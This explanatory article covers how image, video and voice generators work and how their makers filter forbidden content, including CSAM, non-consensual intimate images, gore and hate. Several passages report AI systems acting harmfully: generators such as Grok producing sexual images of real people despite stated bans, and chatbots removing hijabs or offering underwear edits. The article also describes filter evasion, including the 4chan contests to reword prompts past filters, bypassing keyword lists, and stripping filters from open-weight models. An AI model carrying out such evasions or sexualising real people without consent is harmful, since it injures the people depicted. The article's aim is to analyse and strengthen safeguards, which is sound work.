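# Keeping image, video and audio generators from producing disturbing content

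## How generators work and where safeguards sit

An AI generator is a program that makes a new picture, video, recording of speech or piece of music from a request. The request, or prompt, is usually a sentence and may include an uploaded photo or recording. Companies that run generators forbid outputs such as sexual images of real people, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), gore, hate material and imitations of real voices made without consent. They enforce these bans with guardrails, meaning any measures that stop a generator from making or showing forbidden content.

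In late January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. Gizmodo reported that at least one stayed up for 17 hours and drew 45 million views. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer, a free online image tool. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that the makers treated creating the pictures as a contest. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reported that 4chan users had competed daily for weeks to find wording that would get past the filters of Designer and of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

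VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* notes that Designer ran on DALL-E 3 and that both already had built-in prohibitions on requests for explicit imagery. OpenAI told CBS News, in *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, that it tried to filter the most explicit content out of DALL-E's training data, that its own products refused requests naming a public figure, and that the Swift pictures had not come through ChatGPT or its programming interface. If that is right, the pictures came from OpenAI's model, but some of the safeguards that failed were another company's.

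Microsoft tightened Designer's safeguards within days, and the known tricks stopped working. Neil Turkewitz, a former music-industry executive, objected that the fix protected celebrities and might leave less famous people exposed. His objection was reasonable, since a Graphika analyst quoted by CBS News said Swift was not even the public figure most targeted by that 4chan community.

### From noise to a picture

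Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. To train one, developers take a real picture and spoil it by a known amount:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a sets how much of the picture survives. At a = 0.81, the mixture contains 0.9 of the picture and about 0.44 of noise, so a person could still make out the subject. At a = 0.01, it contains 0.1 of the picture and looks like almost pure static. A neural network receives the mixture and the noise level, and estimates the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, over a huge number of pictures and at every noise level.

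Generation runs this backwards. The program starts from pure noise, with no picture underneath. The network estimates the noise as if there were one, and the program removes part of it. The two steps then repeat on the slightly cleaner result, typically tens of times.

Generation takes many steps because the first estimates are bad. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) explains that at high noise, many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. The best estimate under squared error is their average, which is a blur. As noise is removed, fewer pictures fit and the average gets sharper, so broad layout settles early and fine detail late. Picture-checking programs can't reliably assess the blurry estimates for much of the process, so these checks generally run at the end.

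In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model from Stability AI, an encoder first compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. The model does the denoising on that grid, and a decoder expands the result. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, show that the same mathematics applies to the compressed grid and that the process takes substantially less computation. This is part of the reason people can run such models on their own computers.

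Newer systems often use flow matching, in which the network learns a direction from noise to picture. After a rescaling, this is the same process as diffusion, so what follows applies to it too. Some companies don't disclose their method. OpenAI would not say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

### How the prompt steers

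The prompt guides what the picture shows. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the network receives this list at every step. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even when they share no words.

That property explains much about the 4chan contests. A filter built on a list of banned words compares only spellings. Any prompt that conveys nearly the same meaning in words spelled differently from those on the list will pass the filter and still produce the picture, because the generator responds to meaning.

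Supplying the embedding turned out to steer too weakly, and the usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They train one network to do two jobs by randomly blanking out the prompt in some of the training examples. At each step of generation the program then runs the network twice, with the prompt and without it, and combines the two noise estimates:

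e = e(x) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x)]

Here x is the current noisy picture, e(x) is the noise estimate without the prompt, e(x, prompt) is the estimate with it, and e is the estimate the program uses. The weight w multiplies the term in brackets, which is the difference the prompt makes. If one pixel's estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then at w = 5 the program uses 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70, well above both of the network's estimates.

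At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the model follows it in the ordinary way. Above 1, as *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes, the result moves quickly away from what the model would draw unprompted and satisfies the prompt better. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight that is smaller by 1, so their zero is the ordinary case.)

Bayes' rule suggests why exaggerating the difference helps. Under this rule, the probability that a noisy picture x belongs with a given prompt is proportional to p(x given prompt) / p(x). If both noise estimates were exact, the bracket would point along the slope of that probability's logarithm, and removing the exaggerated noise would make the picture more recognisable as what the prompt describes. The generator would in effect contain a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category,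 and would change the picture to raise that score. Ho and Salimans caution that real networks only approximate this, and that the bracket in a trained model need not match any actual classifier.

Higher weights give less varied pictures, and very high ones wash out texture or let one requested attribute interfere with another. Developers accepted these drawbacks, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method. The calculation is the same whatever the prompt describes, so it steers the picture toward a forbidden subject just as strongly as toward a harmless one, unless someone has changed the network or put a check around it.

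### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A generator can draw a teapot made of moss even if its training data contains no moss teapots. People want this ability, but it also allows the generator to make harmful pictures that were not in the training data.

A simplification that Maleki and Pourmoazemi use to explain guidance helps show why. It assumes that, over a small range, the noise estimate changes in proportion to the embedding. The bracket in the formula is then J × c, where c is the embedding and J is a table of sensitivities. If c is roughly the sum of c₁, for a particular person, and c₂, for a kind of scene, then the push towards the combination is the sum of the two separate pushes, because J × (c₁ + c₂) = J × c₁ + J × c₂. The model can have learned one from press photographs and the other from unrelated pictures of different people. Real networks follow this rule less exactly, and the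 disturbance between attributes at high weights is one sign of that, but the approximation works well enough for combinations such as a moss teapot.

Deleting every harmful picture from the training data therefore does not remove a generator's ability to make one. Developers would have to remove one of the elements it combines, such as faces, bodies, blood or uniforms, and these have legitimate uses. We can't tell how much recombination contributed in the Swift case, because OpenAI said it worked to remove the "most explicit" material, and milder sexual content may have remained.

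### Photos, video, voices and music

*A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) notes that the condition in the guidance formula can be text or other types of data, and most other kinds of generation are variations on this approach.

To edit an uploaded photo, a program can add a moderate amount of noise to it and denoise from there instead of starting from pure static. The more noise it adds, the more the prompt can change the photo. Many systems instead feed the photo to the network as a second condition beside the text. Either way, the person's identity comes from the upload, so the model needs no prior knowledge of that person, and filters that look for famous names don't help.

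Video models denoise many frames together to keep them consistent, and *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the same guidance method for them. A checker has far more material to review in a video, and the harm may be in the movement or the soundtrack even when each frame looks harmless.

Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to generate speech in that person's voice. An encoder reduces the recording to an embedding of how the person sounds, and a speech model combines the embedding with a text. The text and the voice are separate inputs, and each may be unobjectionable even when the result is harmful. For example, an ordinary sentence can be fraudulent when it is spoken in the voice of the listener's daughter. Music generators work from a description of style, often with lyrics, and problems tend to come from the words or from the likeness of a known singer. Some speech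 and music systems use diffusion, while others generate the sound piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence.

### One request through a hosted service

A hosted generator runs on the company's computers, and users only send requests and receive results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes one such service in enough detail to follow a request through it. For example, a user might upload a photo of a colleague and type an instruction for changing it.

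The first safeguard applies to the training data. OpenAI used filters to reduce personal information in that data and safety classifiers to reduce harmful material. Developers can also change the model itself, either by training it further to steer it away from certain subjects or by trying to remove a subject from it, a technique known as concept erasure.

When the request arrives, a language model compares it with the company's policy and can refuse it before the image model receives anything. If the request passes, a second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and the uploaded photo together. This is necessary because the colleague's photo is harmless by itself and the instruction might be fine for a cartoon character, but applying the instruction to the photo is a problem.

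Most checks of this kind use a classifier to score each item and block everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful content let through) but increases false positives (harmless content blocked). Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false-positive rate can block many harmless requests. If a thousand of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 950 harmful requests and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten for every correct block. Regularly blocking a legitimate subject, such as breastfeeding or war photography, is called over-refusal.

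After generation, the same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can catch a disturbing picture even when clever wording disguised the request. Two filters in a row that each miss 5% would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent. Errors usually overlap, though less so when one filter checks words and the other checks pixels. Video needs more of these checks. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the service ran prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through its safety models.

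After an image has been delivered, the remaining safeguards rely on detection. OpenAI monitors use and adds two provenance marks, which show that a file came from an AI. One is a metadata label that follows an industry standard called C2PA, and the other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Microsoft warned in a 2024 statement to 404 Media that users who repeatedly try to break its rules could lose access.

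OpenAI's tests give some idea of how the load falls on these positions. The company ran prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures against the whole service. With the model called GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of them ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The average hides a wide spread:

| Kind of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
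|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

For sexual prompts, safety depended almost entirely on blocks, so a weakened filter would matter most there. For the other prompts, most attempts produced acceptable pictures. The figures do not separate blocked requests from blocked pictures, and they come from a fixed set of hostile prompts, so they cannot be used to estimate how many failures occur in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. At that volume, even one miss per million pictures would mean 4,000 misses a week.

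### When the model is a file

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model because its weights, the numbers that training produced, are public. The prompt filter and the picture checker are separate programs, so a user can leave them out.

| Place | Hosted service | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer filters before training | The effect lasts until someone trains the missing material back in |
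| Model | The developer can alter or replace it at any time | Alterations come with the file, and its holder can try to undo them |
| Request | The company runs the filters | The user chooses whether to run any |
| Output | The company checks before showing | The user can delete the check |
| Later use | Logs, account bans, provenance marks | No logs and no account to close; marks often depend on the user's software |

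Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes what a finished model does, makes the safeguards in the first two rows fragile because it takes far less data and computing than the original training. A developer also can't recall a released model, since copies persist.

Safeguards on hosted services can still help even though people can download unguarded models. The 4chan episode is some evidence for this. Graphika reported, in a passage that The Western Journal reprinted, that some participants said they aimed to beat the safeguards of mainstream generators rather than to make realistic sexual content with open-source ones. This is one forum, and the motive is unusual. But a free, easy-to-use website also reaches people who would never install anything, and a working filter probably stops them from making disturbing content.

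### How disturbing content comes about

The simplest way to get disturbing content from a generator is to ask for it when nothing blocks the request. This happens when the operator hasn't forbidden the subject, or has forbidden it but has no filter enforcing the ban, as with much of what xAI's Grok produced in 2025 and 2026. Better classifiers don't help until the operator decides to refuse such requests.

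A disguised request is worded to hide its aim from the filter while still conveying its meaning to the generator. Such prompts, written to get a model to do what its guardrails forbid, are called jailbreaks, and people used them to make the Swift pictures. The natural defence is to check the finished picture.

Users can also spread a request over several turns, each acceptable alone. Editing in rounds is an ordinary feature and a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* quotes a customer who praises the ability to make a substantial edit while keeping the character and composition. A filter that scores each message separately can pass every step of a request spread out this way, so it needs the conversation so far, or at least the current picture.

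When a user uploads a photo or voice recording, the harm often comes from a lack of consent by the person in it, which no classifier can detect from the image or sound. An edit to a holiday photo may be harmless if the photo shows the user but abusive if it shows a classmate. Services therefore have to rely on broader rules, such as refusing certain edits of any real person, which also block some people's harmless requests involving themselves.

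The original developer loses control of a model's safeguards when someone else alters the model. A person can fine-tune an open-weight generator on material its developer left out of the training data, then use it privately or offer it through a website. A nudify tool, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, can run this way, with the operator selling the images that a guardrail would block.

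Finally, generators can produce disturbing output that nobody asked for. A prompt specifies only part of a picture, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If pictures of some group of people in that data were often sexualised or violent, an innocent prompt about them can produce similar pictures. Request filters can't catch this because the prompt contains nothing objectionable. Tests built from hostile prompts, like the ones behind OpenAI's figures, don't measure it either. To measure it, someone has to review the output from a large sample of ordinary requests.

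## Deciding what a generator must refuse

Every safeguard needs a definition of the content it should stop. A classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled according to written rules, so it will probably miss anything the rules leave out.

Companies usually write these rules in advance, but Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, started from what generators produced. They collected prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, including sentences from 4chan posts, and ran them through generators. They grouped similar pictures by running k-means clustering on their embeddings. They then looked through the groups, noted their themes and merged them into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

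The "disturbing" category is a good argument for this method because it included things like distorted faces, which are neither sexual nor exactly violent and which someone writing rules from scratch could easily forget. But this method can identify only harms that are visible in a picture. A fake nude of a classmate can look just like a picture of a consenting adult, so grouping images would not produce a category for missing consent.

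Across four generators of the time, given a mix of hostile and ordinary prompts, 14.56% of the pictures were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.92%. Those models are long out of date, but four of the five categories still match the kinds of prompt in OpenAI's 2026 test results.

### Child sexual abuse material

An AI-generated image can still harm a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that offenders often train models on images of real victims, and that analysts often see new pictures of victims they already know. *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, a review for healthcare workers, reports that survivors of photographed abuse live in constant fear that someone will discover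 the images, and that children who are recognisable in AI-made material may suffer the same trauma. This is less certain because most of the long-term evidence comes from survivors of photographed abuse.

AI-made material also makes real abuse harder to find. IWF analysts used to identify synthetic images by their overly polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) notes that analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim, and that some offenders now claim genuine evidence against them is AI-made. The IWF also argues that this material increases the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children. Its evidence, which comes from analysts' observations and posts on offenders' forums, makes this plausible but can't show that the material causes abuse.

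In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic CSAM, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, or 43% of the total. The 14% rise implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all of it stills, so the number of stills fell by about a third, to 4,586. Of the videos, 65% fell in the most severe legal category, compared with 23% of the AI-made stills and 15% of other stills. A maker that checks only single pictures is therefore missing much of this material.

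The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's own page for 2025 gives 4,586, which would make the rise 38%. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

These are counts of what analysts found, so they can rise because analysts search more as well as because offending increases. AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. But reports from children have risen too. Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery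 was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, since the form doesn't distinguish it from AI.

### Sexual images of people who did not agree

A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image, real or fake, of a person who did not agree to it. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targets of fake ones and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share them.

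Many of the effects the targets described, such as anxiety, shame, withdrawal from friends and dread of background checks by employers, are also known effects of leaked real photos. But targets of fakes also had to prove that the pictures were fake. A woman the researchers call Stella said the man who sent her the pictures insisted that they showed her, and that nobody else would know either way. Another, Taylor, found that one of her managers followed a fake OnlyFans page in her name and thought it was her side job.

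Twenty-five people from a survey panel can describe the harm but can't show how common it is. Surveys of young people have tried to measure that, but their results differ widely. Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 657 US teenagers in late 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557. UNICEF (2026) published estimates from an 11-country study with the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL.

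| Survey | Who answered | Reported a fake sexual image of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | US teenagers | 6% |
| Steel, January 2025 | US teenagers, 13–17 | 36.3% |
| Thorn, November 2025 | US teenagers, 13–17 | 4% |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries, past year only | Up to 4%, depending on the country |

Steel's figure is about nine times Thorn's for the same age group, and how Steel recruited participants probably explains a good part of the gap. Steel showed the questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Parents who already knew of an incident may have been readier to agree. Of the 936 teenagers who then started, 264 gave an age outside the range, which is odd since their parents had put them forward. With 89% of parents dropping out at the first step, it isn't safe to assume that the sample is representative or that the result is a lower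 bound, as Steel claims.

Thorn's sample has problems too. It came from opt-in panels, parents had to consent, and 4% of 657 is only about 26 teenagers, so the fall from 6% to 4% could easily be chance. Boys reported being targets more often than girls (5% against 2%), the reverse of the pattern in the IWF's images, but with so few cases that may also be chance. Still, a figure near 4% fits both Thorn's result and the upper end of UNICEF's range, and would mean one pupil in a class of 25.

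In Thorn's earlier survey, 84% of teenagers considered deepfake nudes harmful, and Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* lists emotional distress and damage to reputation as their main reasons. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that 62% of young people who had not been targeted said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of those who had been targeted did. Makers who wait for complaints will therefore hear about only a minority of cases.

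### Gore, sexual violence and hate

Evidence of harm is thinner here, partly because the people harmed are often viewers. The closest evidence comes from studies of real footage. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed Americans after the Boston Marathon bombing. People who followed six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the attack reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near it. Anxious people may watch more news, so the coverage may not have caused all of the difference.

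Gore does clearer damage when it shows someone real. A fabricated picture of a murder victim's body hurts the family, whatever its effect on strangers. For the same reason, depictions of sexual violence that use a real person's likeness belong in the same category as non-consensual intimate images. The case for refusing is much weaker when the content shows only invented adults, and it rests on the effect on viewers and on what the company is willing to make.

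Hateful pictures harm the people they target, and a generator makes it easy to aim them at someone new. Qu and colleagues tested this by using Stable Diffusion to make variants of existing hateful memes. With the most effective editing method they tried, 24% of the variants kept the original meme's features while showing a newly chosen person or group. Extremist propaganda may also recruit people, but there is much less evidence of this for generated pictures specifically.

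### Faked events and faked people

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices dipped briefly before officials said there had been no explosion. The picture harmed people who acted on it, rather than anyone it showed. A fake picture of a disaster or riot could lead people to make worse decisions than selling shares.

A deepfake of a living person can deceive the public and harm the person depicted, and a cloned voice can also be used for fraud. Fakes of the dead can hurt their relatives and help people deny historical events. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial objected to Facebook pages posting AI-made portraits of invented victims. Such portraits may look respectful, but Holocaust deniers can point to them as examples of faked evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his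 estate complained of disrespectful videos. The company still generally allowed depictions of historical figures, citing free speech, but let representatives of recently deceased people ask it to block those people's likenesses.

### Frightening videos that reach children

WIRED reported in May 2025 that dozens of YouTube channels were showing AI-made cartoons that put familiar characters or cute animals in scenes of gore or abuse. These cartoons are a problem because bright cartoon animals attract small children, even if the pictures were plainly unreal and an adult might find them merely tasteless.

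Pearce and Field (2016) combined studies of frightening television and film and found a fairly small correlation, about 0.18, between watching it and children's fear, anxiety and sadness. That accounts for roughly 3% of the variation between children. Children under ten were more susceptible. This suggests that most children get over a scary video but a few may not. A generator's maker can't know who will watch a video, so much of the job of protecting children falls to the sites that recommend videos. The maker can still have the generator refuse to combine characters aimed at young children with graphic injury, though this would block some parody.

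### Absolute bans and lines that depend on context

Generator makers agree in their written rules on banning CSAM but differ on almost everything else. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* banned CSAM, sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, and the use of people's realistic likenesses without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. OpenAI's separate *Model Spec* (2025), on how its models should behave, ruled out sexual content involving minors in every context but allowed exceptions for erotica and extreme gore in scientific, historical, news and artistic settings.

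The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned content made for pornography or sexual gratification, hate speech, incitement to violence, and deceptive impersonation of anyone "living or dead". It let Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. xAI's much shorter *Acceptable Use Policy* of January 2025 had no general ban on adult sexual content. It forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok later produced many images of both kinds.

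Non-consensual intimate images should also be banned without exception. Because no filter can detect consent, a generator must refuse to make sexual images of any identifiable real person, even when users say the photo is of themselves. This also turns away adults who are telling the truth, but that seems reasonable given how easy it is to make a false claim.

For most other subjects, the same picture can be fine or not:

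| Subject | Legitimate uses | What tends to make it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Wounds and corpses | Surgical teaching, war history, horror films | An identifiable real victim, or a fake presented as news |
| Nudity | Anatomy, breast-cancer leaflets, life drawing, sex education | A real person's likeness, or any doubt that the subject is an adult |
| Hate symbols | History lessons, satire, war films | Praise for the movement, or an attack on a person or group |
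| Public figures | Cartoons, political commentary | A realistic scene that never happened |

The exception for news is the least suited to generators. Social media companies let users post graphic war photographs because they record something that happened. A generator can't record events, so any realistic "war photograph" it produces is a fabrication, however serious the subject. A generated image can still illustrate an article or reconstruct an event, but a drawn style or a clear label would usually serve those purposes.

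Context is also hard to verify. A classifier that examines only the finished picture cannot determine whether it is meant for a nursing textbook, and users can claim any purpose. Makers therefore tend to rely instead on things they can check, such as whether the picture is photorealistic, whether it began as an uploaded photo, and whether the account belongs to an adult.

### A borderline case: the hijab and the dress

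Around late September, Julien Odoul, a French MP from the far-right National Rally, posted on X a photo of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) notes that nobody has established which software altered the photo. The Guardian responded by testing four chatbots on AI-made portraits and published the results on 1 October 2026.

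In tests by The Guardian, ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request. Gemini first refused, saying it couldn't alter a person's appearance without consent, but showed her with her hair uncovered when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which doesn't make images, said it would not do such an edit anyway. The Guardian also tried other religious dress. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, though Gemini removed the turban only after the request was reworded. But ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress.

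When asked how removing a hijab differs from removing a dress, ChatGPT answered that removing a dress would expose the body. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that Grok also offered to change the dress to underwear, so even its protection against sexualised edits was weak. ChatGPT later acknowledged that exposing a hijab wearer's hair "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

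SmarterArticles concludes that these systems refuse requests based on exposed skin. The pattern of refusals is better evidence for this than the chatbots' explanations, because a chatbot can give a plausible reason for a filter's decision without having access to how the filter made it. The test was also small, and the same request can get a different result on another day. All four companies declined to comment.

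A line drawn at exposed skin may be in the wrong place. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that women most feared how fast a fake could spread and pass for credible evidence, and it links the damage to family dynamics and cultural taboos. If a woman's relatives would treat uncovered hair as misconduct, a fake picture showing her hair could do much of the same harm as a fake nude. Odoul's caption, "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE", also made a political example of the woman.

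One possible fix is a list of protected garments, such as the hijab, turban and habit, but it would miss changes to the person's body. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how an AI edit of Rhiannon Morgan's workplace photo smoothed away the signs of her rare skin condition. BBC Wales then found that several AI tools erased visible differences. A broader rule against changing any real person's appearance without consent would cover these cases, but would also stop people from removing a hat or a coffee stain.

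A better rule for this case is probably to refuse to remove religious dress from any photo that appears to show a real person, and to enforce this by comparing the original with the result. The comparison would detect that covered hair had been uncovered whether the user wrote "hijab" or "western", which would close the gap Gemini left. The rule would still block a woman editing her own photo and some costume designers. It also wouldn't help Morgan, who got an edit she hadn't asked for. Preventing that calls for a model that leaves faces alone unless told otherwise.

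### Whether to have guardrails at all

The case for guardrails is mainly that they act before an image exists. Several of the women Flynn and colleagues interviewed said they could never know that an image was gone, since anyone might have saved a copy. Refusing to make the image avoids that problem, and the company running the generator is the only party besides the user involved at that point.

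Fakes take less effort to make with current tools, although photo editing has always allowed them, as objectors point out. Flynn and colleagues note that earlier methods typically needed several source images, specialist software and real skill, while current tools need one photo and a few minutes. One perpetrator they interviewed was surprised at how easy it was, and others described playing around or acting on impulse. People like that would mostly not have taken the time to learn to retouch photographs.

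Others rightly blame the user who made the request, but that doesn't settle what the company should do. Punishment comes only after the image exists, and only if someone identifies who made it. Some users are also children. In Thorn's earlier survey, a fifth of teenagers thought it was legal to make deepfake nudes of someone else, including a minor. They can at least learn otherwise from a refusal before they've made one. And when a generator sexualises someone in response to an innocent prompt, the user isn't to blame.

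The objection that unguarded tools exist anyway is harder to dismiss. The perpetrators in Flynn's study generally didn't have to defeat a mainstream company's filters. One searched on Google, picked a site from a list and uploaded the picture. Thorn found that most of the young people who had made deepfake nudes learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. Better guardrails on ChatGPT or Gemini would not have stopped them, but action by search engines and app stores might have. Mainstream guardrails can still keep a service with hundreds of millions of users from becoming the easiest such tool to use. The Grok episode showed how quickly that can happen once a popular generator allows such requests.

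Free expression is the objection that ought to change how companies write their rules. Over-refusal affects nurses, historians, horror writers and artists who work with the nude, and when a few companies make most of the world's generated pictures, their private rules can narrow lawful speech much as a law would. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, accepted much of this in March 2025, writing that the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm, and that employees of AI labs shouldn't be the arbiters of what people may create. Public opinion leans towards restriction. In a poll for the IWF, 82% of UK adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, but they were answering a question about the worst uses, so the result tells us little about whether they would want a medical illustrator turned away.

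The last two objections partly offset each other. If unguarded tools are a real alternative, a refusal by a mainstream generator prevents less abuse, but it also restricts less speech, because the horror writer can use those tools too. In practice, both abusers and legitimate users mostly choose whatever tool is convenient, so a refusal that stops a casual abuser also stops a teacher preparing a lesson on the Holocaust. This is a reason to keep absolute bans few and strict, and to spend most of the effort on distinguishing the teacher's request from the abuser's.

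## Removing harmful material from the training data

Before training a generator, its maker can remove forbidden pictures from the training data. The main difficulty is the amount of data. LAION-5B, the dataset behind the early Stable Diffusion models, had more than 5.8 billion entries, which the German non-profit LAION had collected automatically from the web. A person checking one picture a second without a break would need about 185 years to check them all. Makers therefore use hash matching to identify known files and classifiers to check the rest.

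### Matching known pictures

Child-protection organisations such as the IWF and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) keep lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from abuse images that analysts have already identified. A generator's maker computes the same kind of hash for every picture in its dataset and deletes any picture whose hash is on a list. Nobody at the company has to look at an illegal picture or keep a copy for comparison.

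A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. One example is Meta's PDQ, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists among its tools for developers. PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. For each pattern it stores a 1 if stronger than the median and a 0 if weaker. Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality hardly affects these patterns, so only a few of the 256 digits change. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits. Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 digits or fewer.

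Hash matching can't find new abuse material, because the lists contain only pictures that an analyst has seen. Allowing a bigger difference between hashes doesn't help, because it mostly adds matches to harmless pictures with a similar layout.

### Classifiers for the rest

OpenAI described in 2022 how it built classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data of DALL-E 2. Staff wrote a definition of each category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not. To reduce false positives, people then labelled pictures that the current version of the classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, the company found examples that the classifier tended to get wrong, searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures, and had people label those too.

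OpenAI set its filters' final threshold low. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed material broke no rule. The company accepted these false positives because it reasoned that it could always teach a model something later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder.

Developers can't collect images of child abuse to train classifiers, since possessing them is illegal in most countries. According to Tech Policy Press, some classifiers learn from real abuse images held by authorised organisations, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined classifiers can miss images where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

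In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images, which it had trained with NCMEC's help. OpenAI estimates that, on pictures uploaded by users, it would flag 48% fewer images than the previous tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed a share of images two and a half to four times as large for Black children. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, because other makers of such classifiers release no comparable figures.

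### The LAION-5B audit

Until late 2023, nobody had measured how much abuse material LAION-5B contained. People had seen worrying captions, but searching for the pictures would have been illegal. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked without viewing the pictures. LAION-5B holds links, captions and scores but no pictures, so he could send the links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.

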